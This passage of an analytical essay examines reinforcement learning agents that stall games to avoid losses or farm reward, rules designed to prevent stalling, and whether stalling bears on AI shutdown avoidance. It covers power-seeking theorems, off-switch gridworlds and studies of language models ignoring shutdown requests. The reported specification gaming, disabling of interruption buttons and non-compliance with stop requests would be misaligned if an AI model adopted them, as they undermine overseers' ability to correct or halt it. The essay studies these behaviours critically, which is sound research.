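| 10% | 180 decisions | 12 seconds | −0.35 |
| 5% | 360 decisions | 24 seconds | −0.22 |
| 1% | 1,800 decisions | 2 minutes | −0.05 |
| 0% | Endless | Endless | 0 |

Losing at once would return −1, so pausing is better in every row, but only slightly better for a player that acts entirely at random. Many agents act mostly at random at first and less so as training goes on, so the pause would look least useful early in training, when the agent is trying everything for the first time. This applies to SARSA(λ), the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues used, because its estimates include the effects of the agent's random actions. Q-learning's estimates don't, so in principle a Q-learning agent could value the pause at close to 0 much earlier.

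An agent could also learn to pause again immediately after an accidental press. The game would then advance by about one decision every two minutes. If the agent first paused a full second before the loss, that second would last about half an hour. If it paused at the last possible moment, as playfun did, the first accidental press would lose the game, and the chance of at least one such press in a five-minute episode is about 92%. Playfun could safely wait that long because it never pressed a button at random once it had chosen its next ten frames, but a learning agent has a reason to pause earlier.

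The full Nintendo set makes the pause less stable still. Half of its combinations include Start, so under the same simple rule a random player would pause for about two decisions, and an agent with 1% random actions for about 200, or 13 seconds. (Many games ignore a button that the player merely keeps holding down, which would lengthen these pauses a bit.)

Stalls that need an exact sequence of actions are far harder to find. With 18 equally likely actions, a particular sequence of five takes 1.9 million decisions to appear on average, which is about 35 hours of game time. A sequence of six takes 26 days. The sequence also has to occur in a situation where it is useful.

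Many Atari experiments deliberately make exact sequences of moves harder to carry out. To stop agents from memorising a fixed series of moves, Toromanoff and colleagues used "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. A sequence of five button presses would go through as chosen only about 24% of the time. Sticky actions hardly affect an agent that does nothing, because its previous action is the same as its new one.

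Agents in the two-player Pong experiment could stall by waiting to serve, which takes no skill, or by keeping up a rally, which requires reliably returning the ball. Five reward settings gave them a reason to do both. They served slowly in all five but learned very long rallies in only two.

Agents also miss ways of surviving longer that would help them a great deal. In River Raid, the player flies a plane and has to collect fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the player fly further. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents don't learn that fuel is useful and die quickly as a result. Refuelling isn't stalling, since it leads to more scoring, but agents face a similar problem in learning it, because its benefit comes later than the points for shooting.

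### Weak players that wait and strong players that last

An agent's skill affects both whether a stall is worthwhile and whether the agent can carry it out. Refusing to serve in Tennis benefits only a weak agent, while an endless rally or prolonged dodging requires an agent that already plays fairly well. Long episodes are therefore an ambiguous sign of skill, since both very weak and very strong agents produce them.

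Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN five times each on Asteroids. In all five Rainbow-IQN runs, the agent was still playing and increasing its score after 100 hours, which they call infinite game time. None of the Rainbow runs reached this point.

These episodes look like survival rather than stalling. Because play ends after five minutes without reward, an agent that lasts 100 hours has to score at least 1,200 times. A ship could meet that limit by mostly dodging and firing every few minutes. But dodging earns no points in itself, and discounting makes points worth more the sooner they come, so the agent has a reason to keep shooting.

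The contrast between the two agents is unlikely to be luck, although it comes from a selected sample. Toromanoff and colleagues repeated only 14 of their 61 games and gave priority to those where the two agents' first scores had differed most, so the first pair of runs is weak evidence. In the other four pairs, Rainbow-IQN succeeded all four times and Rainbow failed all four times. If four successes were distributed at random among those eight runs, all of them would go to Rainbow-IQN only 1 time in 70.

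The two agents played the same game with the same rewards and controls for the same number of frames. They differed mainly in how they predict the range of possible returns and in how strongly their training favours surprising experiences. If these differences can determine whether an agent survives indefinitely, they could plausibly also determine whether an agent finds a difficult stall. A result from one algorithm may not carry over to another, even if every run of the first produced the same result.

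Frame caps hide differences between agents. In Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score rises roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute cap gives about six times the score of a five-minute one. Several well-known agents have almost identical Atlantis scores because they all reached the same cap. Rainbow-IQN beat the human world record in four games without a cap, but in none with a five-minute cap. Counting every capped episode as a stall would include the best Atlantis players along with the idle Tennis players.

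### What the listed cases have in common

People usually learn about these behaviours from collections of examples, especially the *Specification Gaming Examples* list, which the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains. A copy whose newest case dates from 2021 has 62 entries, and the live list has grown since.

The table below sorts the entries by their effect on the length of a game or task. An entry counts as postponing the end if the program prevents an end that a game, level or task would otherwise reach, and as hastening the end if the program cuts short a life or a match.

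| Effect | Search | Reinforcement learning | Evolution | Mixed, other or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpones the end, probably to avoid a loss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Postpones the end, probably to collect reward | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Hastens the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 46 |
| Total | 3 | 26 | 25 | 8 | 62 |

The four cases in the top row are:

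- the Tetris pause, found by search;
- the strategy-game programs that evolved to crash their matches;
- the Go program that learned to pass forever, which probably combined learning with search;
- an agent trained inside a learned imitation of a shooting game, which moved in such a way that the monsters' fireballs never formed.

The last of these exploits errors in the imitation, which removes the danger more than it delays an inevitable defeat. None of the four is a clear case of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent stalling to avoid a loss.

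Reinforcement learning has more entries in the second row. They include the boat in the lagoon, the agent that kept killing the first enemy in Elevator Action, and a 1998 bicycle agent. The bicycle agent was rewarded for staying upright and for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal. Another entry is an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that used a bug to stay in the treasure room at the end of a level and collect unlimited points.

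The three entries that hasten the end are the deliberate deaths in Bubble Bobble and Road Runner, and the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents.

Some placements are arguable. The Q*bert agent that died for extra lives shortened each life but prolonged the game, so it counts as postponing the end. The nudging agent in pinball both scored points and kept the ball in play. An evolved four-legged robot wedged the ball it was meant to carry into a leg joint, where it could never drop. This case counts as neither because the robot kept moving across the floor, but someone could reasonably put it in the top row. Most cases have nothing to do with how long a game lasts, and moving one or two entries wouldn't change that.

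### Why the list can't give a rate

The table isn't evidence that reinforcement learning agents rarely stall to avoid losing. People submit cases they find striking to the list through a public form, and nobody submits the runs where an agent could have stalled but didn't. Without those runs, the rate of stalling can't be calculated.

The number of stalls is also unknown. Four entries on the list would correspond to eight stalls if half of all stalls were listed, or to 4,000 if only 1 in 1,000 were.

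The list takes its Elevator Action case from a paper by Toromanoff and colleagues, which also describes agents that avoid serving in Tennis. The Tennis case is probably the best-supported example of a learning agent stalling, but the 2021 copy of the list omits it, which shows how much the choice of entries matters. Perhaps nobody submitted it because an agent standing still makes a dull video.

The counts by method are also a poor guide to which methods stall most. All three search entries come from playfun, one person's project, and reflect his habit of publishing odd results. Of the 25 evolution entries, 14 came from or through a single collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Without it, evolution would look much less prone to specification gaming.

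The list is still useful for showing that something can happen, because one confirmed case is enough, however it was selected. Researchers can also use the list to find tricks to check for when they design a reward.

### How many runs actually stalled

To measure how often learning agents find the stall, a study would have to train many agents in a game where stalling is possible and worthwhile, and count how many of them stall. None of the studies covered so far does quite this.

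Bellemare and colleagues came closest to measuring how often a learning agent finds the stall. They ran each of their five Tennis agents 30 times, but reported average scores rather than the number of runs that stalled.

If all 30 runs of one agent did stall, that would be strong evidence that the agent usually stalls in that game. If its true stall rate were below about 90%, the chance of all 30 runs stalling would be less than 5%. The result would be much weaker evidence about other games, since the same agents failed to find the idle policy in Double Dunk and Journey Escape.

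The evidence for newer agents is limited, despite their long training. Toromanoff and colleagues repeated 14 games but not Tennis, so their Tennis scores of about zero come from one run of each agent. They did repeat Krull, and they name it as a game where an agent got stuck in a scoring loop, but they don't report how many runs contained the loop.

Five runs with the same outcome are still consistent with a wide range of probabilities for that outcome. If the outcome has a 55% chance in each run, it will occur in all five about 1 time in 20.

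The evolved agent that found the blinking-platform bug in Q*bert triggered it in 8 of 30 test games. That count measures how reliably one trained agent repeats the trick, not how often new training runs would produce such an agent, a rate that could be much higher or lower.

A researcher could fairly easily get the missing count for Tennis by training 30 agents from different random starting points and counting those that served regularly at first and almost never by the end. Repeating this with different algorithms and shares of random actions would show which of these factors matters most.

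## Rules and penalties designed to prevent stalling

A game that never ends can hold up a whole experiment, and most of the rules researchers use against stalling solve that problem. To stop an agent from learning to stall, a rule must also make stalling worth less to the agent than losing, and few of the rules do that.

### Frame caps

ALE originally capped episodes at 18,000 frames (five minutes), but much of the later work used a cap of 108,000 frames (30 minutes). When an episode reaches the cap, it ends and the agent keeps its score.

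Toromanoff and colleagues argue that a cap doesn't stop a Tennis agent from refusing to serve, since the agent still finishes with 0 instead of −24. They say the cap also distorts the scores in every other game.

Published Tennis scores support them on the first point, with agents scoring at or near 0 under both five-minute and 30-minute caps. Toromanoff and colleagues report zeros for their own Rainbow at three time limits, but these are weaker evidence than they look. All three scores were recorded during the same training, so they don't show whether training under a different cap changes the behaviour.

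A designer could add a penalty at the cap, but discounting makes a late penalty almost worthless. Suppose an agent can lose L points now, or stall for T steps and then receive a penalty of P. Stalling is worse only if

γ^T × P > L

With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, a penalty that arrives after five seconds (75 steps) has to be larger than 2.1 points. A penalty at the end of a five-minute cap would have to be larger than 4 × 10¹⁹ points. Many Atari agents also clip their rewards, which would reduce even that penalty to 1 point.

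*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) mentions that discounting discourages agents from postponing scoring. This is true of points an agent gains, but discounting also encourages the agent to postpone losing points.

### Limits on time without reward

Without a cap on episode length, some episodes of BattleZone and Yars' Revenge never ended because the emulator froze. Toromanoff and colleagues found the bug by chance, suspect that it affects other games, and warn that one unhandled freeze can spoil a whole training run.

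One set of rules ends an episode after five minutes without reward, so that a freeze doesn't use up much of an agent's training. With only the overall limit of 100 hours per episode, one freeze would take up 21.6 million frames, or 11% of the agent's training. The five-minute rule reduces that to 18,000 frames.

For a Tennis agent that won't serve, this rule works just like a five-minute cap. Agents that play well benefit because they can continue for as long as they keep scoring. The rule could also cut off an agent that is still searching for a distant reward, as an ordinary five-minute cap would.

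Fan considers unlimited episodes unreasonable because an agent can circle forever in games like Kangaroo. The no-reward rule doesn't stop an agent that picks up a few points on every lap. Fan prefers a 30-minute cap, partly because it requires agents to reach a high score quickly. The objection to unlimited episodes is fair, because an agent that repeats a scoring loop for 100 hours earns about 200 times as many points as it would in 30 minutes, without playing any better.

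Toromanoff and colleagues make good arguments against time caps. Human players set their records over several hours of play, so an agent limited to 30 minutes often can't match them. Inconsistent caps have also led to errors. The highest published score in Atlantis, 2,311,815, is almost certainly wrong, they argue, because it seems impossible to reach in the 30 minutes allowed.

The choice of time limit matters mostly in games that agents already play well. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the human record scores 100%, Rainbow-IQN's median score was 2.6% with a five-minute cap and 3.1% without one. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by reporting scores at several time limits, as Toromanoff and colleagues did. But neither side's rule gives a weak Tennis agent a reason to serve.

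### Counting a stall as a loss

Black, Terry and Santos (2020), in *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, extended ALE to games between learning agents. In Double Dunk, Othello, Tennis and Video Checkers, one player can hold up the game indefinitely by not acting. They therefore made a player who stalls for several hundred frames lose the game and receive the negative reward for losing.

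Declaring a loss for any player who refuses to move should work well in a board game where only the result counts, because stalling can then delay a loss but not prevent it. Some benefit from stalling remains: with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per frame, a delay of 300 frames shrinks a 1-point loss to about 0.05.

In Tennis, the effect of a stalling penalty depends on its size, which Black and colleagues don't give. If stalling ended the match and lost the player only 1 point, the rule would encourage players to stall when they would otherwise lose all 24 points. To prevent this, the penalty has to be at least as large as everything the player would have lost by playing on.

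The current documentation describes a different rule. According to the Farama Foundation's *Tennis*, a page about the version in PettingZoo, a library of games for several agents, a player who hasn't served within three seconds loses 1 point and the timer resets. The Farama Foundation's *Double Dunk* gives players two seconds to choose a strategy before the same penalty applies, and two-player Pong allows two seconds for a serve, according to the Farama Foundation. (The version history for Tennis includes the entry "No action timer". This probably means a timer for taking no action, since the page still describes one.)

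The table compares the rules for a Tennis player who would lose every point of a set. The third and fourth rows show why the size of the penalty matters, using penalties that are not in the documentation.

| Rule | Score if the player never serves | Score if the player serves and loses every point |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5 or 30 minutes | 0 | −24 |
| Five minutes without reward | 0 | −24 |
| Stalling ends the match and subtracts 1 point | −1 | −24 |
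| Stalling ends the match and subtracts 24 points | −24 | −24 |
| 1 point off every three seconds, for five minutes | −100 | −24 |

Only the repeated timer makes refusing to serve clearly worse than losing. Its penalties come early enough to keep most of their value after discounting. Because they are 1 point each, reward clipping doesn't reduce them, as it would a single 24-point penalty. A player can still wait almost three seconds before each serve without a penalty, but it can't stall for the whole match.

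The timer also helps an agent that hasn't learned the controls. To choose a strategy in Double Dunk, a player has to hold one action for a few steps and then release it. Without a timer, failing to do this earns a reward of 0, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong.

These timers have two drawbacks. When one player loses a point to the timer, the other gains nothing, so the game is no longer zero-sum. A designer also has to know in advance where each game can get stuck, which is awkward for a benchmark meant to test agents without game-specific help.

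For the single-player Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the Farama Foundation still lists Tennis among eight games that stay frozen until the player presses a button or moves. It suggests automatically pressing the starting button after each reset. In Tennis, this would trigger only the first serve, and the agent could refuse to make the next one. Automatically pressing the button before every serve would prevent the agent from refusing to serve.

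### Penalties for time and unfinished matches

Mohan made several changes at once after the simulated tennis agent got stuck in defensive loops. He added a small penalty for unfinished matches and larger penalties per step, adjusted how rallies develop, and rewarded attacking shots. He also cut the penalty for losing a point from 5 to 1, which lowers the share of points an agent must win to break even.

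If a match reaches the 750-step cap, the simulator now declares a winner by comparing sets, then games, then points. This prevents a player who is behind from avoiding a loss by stalling, but it gives a player who is ahead a reason to slow down, because reaching the cap secures the win.

The penalty for an unfinished match was probably too distant to have much influence early in the match. Mohan's agent used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so at the start, a penalty 750 steps away is discounted to about 0.05% of its value. The agent's 18 inputs include the score, fatigue and the length of the rally, but not the number of steps left, so it can't learn to hurry as the step limit approaches, except by estimating the time from the score.

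The loops stopped, or at least became rare, and matches in the final version typically lasted between 150 and 650 steps. Mohan reports no run with only one of the changes, so it isn't possible to tell which of them worked.

### How human games handle delay

Tennis also limits stalling by human players, using a timer much like PettingZoo's. According to *Time Violations*, a guide from the sports-data company Sportradar, players have 25 seconds between points. The first violation brings a warning. After that, a server gets a fault and a receiver loses the point. The opponent wins any point lost this way, so the game stays zero-sum.

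The NBA adopted its 24-second shot clock in 1954, after teams that were ahead had taken to stalling by holding the ball. A team that doesn't shoot in time loses possession but no points. Mohan's simulator could use a similar rule, since its cap now rewards a player for slowing down when ahead.

Chess has several rules against delay, and they affect the losing player differently. A player who runs out of time on the clock normally loses. But a player can claim a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The fifty-move rule resembles the limit on time without reward, because it depends on progress rather than total time. The two draw rules end the game without penalizing the player who was about to lose, so a player in a hopeless position has good reason to force a draw by repetition.

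A designer who trains a program can make draws less attractive by giving them a penalty of d. If a win is worth W and a loss costs L, playing on is better than forcing a draw when the chance of winning is above

(L − d)/(W + L)

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a program should play on rather than force a draw when its chance of winning is above a certain threshold. That threshold is 50% if a draw scores 0, 25% if it scores −0.5, and zero if it scores −1. When a draw scores −1, the program gains nothing by forcing one, but it should also take wild risks in balanced positions, because even a 1% chance of winning is better than a certain draw.

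Go mostly avoids stalling, because two passes in a row end the game and a losing player who passes usually loses sooner. Its ko rule also forbids a capture that would restore the previous position, which prevents the simplest endless cycle. Banning a move in this way works without any penalty, provided the designer has thought of every move that allows a stall.

### When the time penalty is too large

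A penalty for every step is simpler than a serve timer because the designer doesn't need to know how an agent might stall. But it also applies to normal play, and an agent can avoid further penalties by losing on purpose.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss costs 1, and there is no discounting. A normal match takes 2,000 steps, an agent can lose deliberately in 500, and stalling lasts until a cap at 4,500. For an agent that wins 10% of the matches it plays normally, the average returns are:

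| Penalty per step | Stall until the cap | Play normally | Lose quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.45 | −1.00 | −1.05 |
| 0.0003 | −1.35 | −1.40 | −1.15 |
| 0.001 | −4.50 | −2.80 | −1.50 |

Normal play is never the best choice for this agent. As the penalty rises, its best choice switches directly from stalling to losing on purpose. With these numbers, an agent must win about 19% of its matches for any penalty to make normal play the best choice. Even an agent that wins half its matches does best by losing quickly once the penalty exceeds about 0.0007 per step.

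This is a serious weakness, because agents are most likely to learn to stall early in training, when they lose almost every match. A serve timer avoids this problem because it penalizes only the wait before a serve. Training can also start against weaker opponents, as Mohan's did, so that the agent wins often enough from the beginning for normal play to be worthwhile.

### Precautions as evidence of stalling

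These rules are only weak evidence that agents stall. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that an agent could refuse to serve in Tennis, but they had not seen one do so. Black and colleagues changed the rewards in games where a player can stall, but did not report that any agent had stalled. Toromanoff and colleagues introduced their no-reward limit because of a bug in the emulator. Of these researchers, only Mohan made changes in response to agents he had seen drag out their matches.

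Designers have good reason to guard against stalling even if it is rare, since a single endless game can stop an experiment. They can also see from a game's rules, without training any agents, that a player could refuse to serve.

Precautions against stalling also make it harder to study. Black and colleagues report that their trained Tennis agent moved quickly to a good position for receiving a basic serve and then stayed there. It trained with the rule against stalling, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it would have refused to serve without the rule. Training the same agents without the rule and comparing how long they wait to serve would answer this directly.

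## Whether stalling is evidence of learned self-protection

Some researchers treat an agent that keeps a game going as a small-scale version of an AI system that resists shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that a reinforcement learning agent in an open-ended game will probably avoid actions that end the game, because it can't affect its reward afterwards. The paper gives this as an example of why a power-seeking AI system would avoid shutdown.

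Applied to stalling, the argument has three premises:

1. Training on outcomes rewards an agent for postponing a costly ending.
2. Agents learn to postpone the ending without representing their own survival.
3. What they learn carries over to new situations, including a person trying to shut them down.

The game cases give decent support to the claims about training and survival. But they offer almost no evidence that stalling carries over to other settings, and the argument for learned self-protection fails without such evidence.

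### What the game cases support

Training rewards delay when the penalty for waiting is small enough, but it also rewards an early ending when most rewards are negative, so it doesn't favour long episodes in general. A defender of the argument can reply that people mostly train agents to complete tasks, so an agent interrupted before it finishes loses the reward for completion, whatever reward it gets at each step.

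None of these cases requires an agent to represent its own survival. An agent that refuses to serve in Tennis only needs to estimate a higher value for waiting than for pressing the button. The evolved programs that crashed their matches didn't need to detect that they were losing, and the Tetris pause came from a search over the next few seconds of play.

"Self-protection" is therefore a doubtful name for the behaviour. If one low value estimate explains the refusal to serve, the refusal isn't evidence of a broader aim of staying in operation. The inner explanation seems not to matter in practice for a system that disables its off switch, because such a system is hard to stop whether or not it has a concept of being off. But that argument applies to stalling only if the habit carries over to other settings, since a habit tied to the serve button in Tennis is harmless anywhere else.

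The Atari agents can't show whether stalling is evidence of learned self-protection. Researchers trained each Tennis agent only on that game, so they can't check whether the habit appears in other situations. The agents also can't learn anything from being shut down. A lost point lowers an agent's reward, but no reward follows when a researcher stops the program after 200 million frames.

Some learned behaviour carries over to changed conditions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) discusses agents trained on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agents ignored it and went to the end of the level. However, a level with the coin moved is much more like the training game than a situation in which a person has an off switch.

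### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Two theoretical results about shutdown do not rely on stalling as evidence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies optimal policies, which earn the highest possible return under a given reward function, but training often produces policies that are not optimal.

Their setting is a finite Markov decision process, a fixed list of situations (states) with fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, such as "game over". The main result about shutdown covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. This average depends only on the states where the agent ends up, not on rewards along the way.

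Suppose an agent can end up permanently in "game over", room A or room B, and these give 1, 2 and 3 points per step in some order. "Game over" gives the most points in two of the six possible orders, so the agent should avoid it in the other four. With 999 rooms instead of two, it should avoid "game over" in 999 of every 1,000 possible orders.

The general result covers every possible way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. As long as the agent could also stay forever in some other state, avoiding the terminal state is optimal under at least as many of these shuffled versions as entering it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. Once a ghost catches the player, only "game over" remains, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of rewarding the game's states, including many unrelated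 to the usual score.

A permanently paused game, however, is also a single state that the agent stays in, so by the same count, ending up elsewhere is better under most shuffled rewards. The theorem therefore predicts survival in Pac-Man but not the stall in Tetris.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result counts all shuffled rewards equally, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the key conclusions to generalize. They further conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorem does not cover this, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that they don't argue for it at length.

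The gap between optimal and learned policies is large in Atari games, where several agents missed even the idle policy in Double Dunk.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that training gives an agent a goal, modelled as a reward function that may differ from the one the designers used. The only requirement on this goal is that the agent's behaviour in training is optimal for it. The agent then meets a situation unlike any in training, where one of its available actions would shut it down.

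The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the learned goal gives 20 points for shutting down, received once, and 1 point per step for staying in a certain room. With γ = 0.9, staying in the room forever is worth 10 points, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 point and staying in the room forever worth 200, so the agent stays on. Neither state came up in training, so the swapped goal fits the training behaviour just as well. With nine such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that favour staying on. In general, with n rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

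This result holds only if the discount factor is high and rewards are never negative. With negative rewards the argument tends to reverse, because an agent that shuts down is penalized once, while one that stays on is penalized repeatedly. The result also assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to that last assumption. Modern systems learn general features of situations, so an agent that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another kind just because it's new. An agent could likewise learn from experience that it should honour shutdown requests. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifications they would like others to relax, but without it the theorem gives no probability that an agent will avoid shutdown.

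Thorstad's objection makes stalling more relevant. If training shapes what agents do in new situations, a habit of postponing endings might carry over, but so might a habit of stopping on request. If goals for new situations are random, the n/(n + 1) bound is the same whether or not the agent stalled in training, so the theorem can't support an inference from stalling to shutdown avoidance.

Neither proof shows what current systems do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic rather than experimental, and calls it an open question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

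### Off switches in small gridworlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues tested this question directly in an early experiment, reported in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They trained agents in simple worlds made of square cells. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal through a corridor containing an interruption cell, which had a 50% chance of holding the agent in place for the rest of the episode. The agent could prevent the interruption by first stepping on a button, but this made its path longer.

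Reaching the goal earned 50 points and ended the episode, each step subtracted 1 point, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps. An agent that ignores the button then gets 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, or −30 on average. An agent that uses the button gets 40 points minus 1 for each extra step, so the button is worth using unless it adds more than 70 steps.

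Leike and colleagues wanted agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption. They tested two deep learning algorithms:

- A2C learned to press the button. It learns from what happens under its own current policy, so the interruptions lowered its estimate of the direct path.
- Rainbow, the algorithm that apparently refuses to serve in Tennis, was indifferent to the interruptions, as earlier theoretical work had predicted for Q-learning.

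Rainbow's result depended on an implementation detail. When the interruption replaced its chosen move, Rainbow had to learn from the move actually made. It then associated getting stuck with the replacement move, not the move towards the goal.

The researchers trained each algorithm from 20 random starting points for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The comparison shows that the learning algorithm matters, but it doesn't measure how often agents disable off switches.

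Disabling the off switch also isn't stalling, because it shortens the episode. An interrupted agent stays in the episode until step 100, while an agent that presses the button to disable the switch reaches the goal and finishes sooner. A2C learned to press the button, which protected its path to the goal. Rainbow left the off switch alone, although disabling it would have raised its return. The Tennis and gridworld agents were separate networks, so comparing them doesn't test whether a habit carries over. But it does show that an algorithm can produce stalling in one task without producing shutdown avoidance in another.

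Small changes to a gridworld can determine whether an agent trained with the same algorithm learns to disable the button that interrupts it. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) proposed moving an interrupted agent into a simulation so that it would lose no reward. They also tested a weaker version that returned control to the agent immediately. With this weaker version, the agent never learned to disable the button in 10,000 trials in one layout, but disabled it every time after they moved the button by one cell and changed a reward. With the full method, the agent left the button alone in the changed layout too.

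Later work has concentrated on training agents not to favor longer or shorter episodes. Thorstad describes gridworlds by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in which agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the game. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents often learn to press it, because a longer game contains more coins. Cullen and colleagues instead trained agents to vary the game's length at random while collecting as many coins as possible in the time available. These agents came close to the best possible result on both measures. Thorstad objects that this approach sacrifices performance whenever a longer episode would be more useful.

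The agent in the coin example, like those in the scoring loops, extends an episode to collect more reward. The Lunar Lander agents that stayed in the air to avoid emergency stops are a better recent example of avoiding interruption, but their reward function penalized each stop.

### Language models that take longer when they fail

A language model can prolong a training episode without a pause button, because its own policy determines the episode's length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that an episode usually ends when the model produces a marker that closes its answer.

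In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a small model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed to solve. Every answer ended with the same reward, −0.5. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, went down as the answers got longer.

This looks like stalling, but a longer wrong answer didn't earn a higher return. Training of this kind usually has γ = 1 and no penalty per token (a word or piece of a word), so the return is −0.5 at any length. The pressure comes from the way PPO assigns blame. With a common setting, the blame for a bad result shrinks by 5% for each token further back, so in total it amounts to about 20 tokens' worth. PPO then averages this over the whole answer. If the algorithm's own value estimates are close to zero, the average loss for an answer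 of T tokens is roughly

(20 × 0.5)/T

or 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000.

Fatemi and colleagues call their result direct evidence that minimizing the loss makes answers longer, but the evidence is weaker than that because the loss under this formula falls whenever answers get longer, whatever the reason. A run without the averaging would be a better test. They also distinguish the effect from reward hacking (another name for specification gaming), since the model isn't exploiting a badly designed reward.

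*RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers a more useful comparison in its study of GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question and spreads the result evenly over the answer's tokens. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Training with a similar method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

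Failure doesn't always make answers longer. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on problems it couldn't solve, every answer got the same score, so the penalty disappeared and the minimum answer length fell sharply.

Models can also write longer answers just because the reward favors length. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models exploited rewards meant to encourage longer answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that answers grew without limit when its training reward had no length penalty, but shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO. The growth in both papers resembles a scoring loop more than an attempt to avoid failure.

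Agents that act over many steps, for example by searching the web, are closer to game players. These agents often get stuck repeating the same few actions. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that such loops often reflect a poor internal model of the environment. If so, agents stuck in these loops would be more like the idle Breakout agents than the Tennis agents.

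Reinforcement learning can also remove these loops. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), training cut a search agent's average number of turns from about 30 to 24, and the share of attempts that reached their limit from about 28% to 2%. If training generally taught agents to use up their limits, we would expect both figures to rise.

There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests whether language-model agents run out the clock when they are likely to fail. One could be fairly simple. Give an agent tasks with a step limit, some of them impossible, and award 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If running out of steps scores 0, the agent gets a higher return by not answering whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. If running out also scores −1, that advantage disappears. An agent that had learned to stall should use far more steps on the impossible tasks under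 the first rule than under the second. (Declining to answer when unsure can be sensible, so the experiment should also include a free "I don't know" option.)

### Language models asked to stop

Tests of shutdown requests are more common. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recorded sessions of software work. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, six kinds of request and ten points in each session. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a second set and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate for any model on one of these sets was 11.7%.

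These rates are low but not zero, and a general preference for continuing does not explain them well. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when the message said the task had been cancelled. In the developer conversations, the rate was 0.3% for cancelled tasks and 2.7% for a plain instruction to stop. A model that favoured continuing for its own sake would have no obvious reason to stop more readily when its task is cancelled. The requests also differed in wording and apparent authority, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

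Uncertainty about who sent the request may also matter. In earlier runs on the two sets of programming tasks, the models couldn't check the sender, and they failed to comply about 12% of the time. Biyani and colleagues recorded the models' stated reasons for continuing but caution that these don't establish the models' motivation.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which three of thirteen models often kept solving maths problems despite being warned of a shutdown. Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour in two of the three. A DeepMind team found that further clarification eliminated the behaviour in the leading models it tested. This suggests that the models were often resolving a conflict between instructions, though one model in the original experiment remained much harder to redirect.

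These experiments test how models respond to shutdown requests. None compares models that learned to stall in training with models that didn't, so they aren't evidence about whether stalling in games or other tasks leads models to resist shutdown.

### Habit, general preference or planning

A stall could have three explanations. The agent could have learned a habit specific to one situation, such as not pressing the serve button in Tennis. It could have a general preference for continuing, which would also appear in unfamiliar tasks. Or it could be planning, by predicting that it will be stopped and choosing actions to prevent that.

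A researcher could test whether stalling is a local habit or creates a general preference for continuing by training two groups of agents on the same varied set of games. Postponing a loss would raise the return for one group, while a penalty for delay would cancel that gain for the other. Both groups would then play a new game in which they could postpone the ending but would gain nothing from it. The first group should delay the ending more often if stalling creates a general preference, whereas the groups should behave alike if it is a local habit.

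To find evidence of planning, a researcher would have to look at what an agent does before the ending is close. The researcher could tell some agents that the session will end in an hour, tell others that it won't, and give both a harmless way to extend it that they have never used. An agent that plans to continue should extend the session mainly when it expects the ending, without having to learn this by trial and error. It should also stop trying if it learns that the extension doesn't work. An agent with only a learned preference would need to experience similar endings before its behaviour changed.

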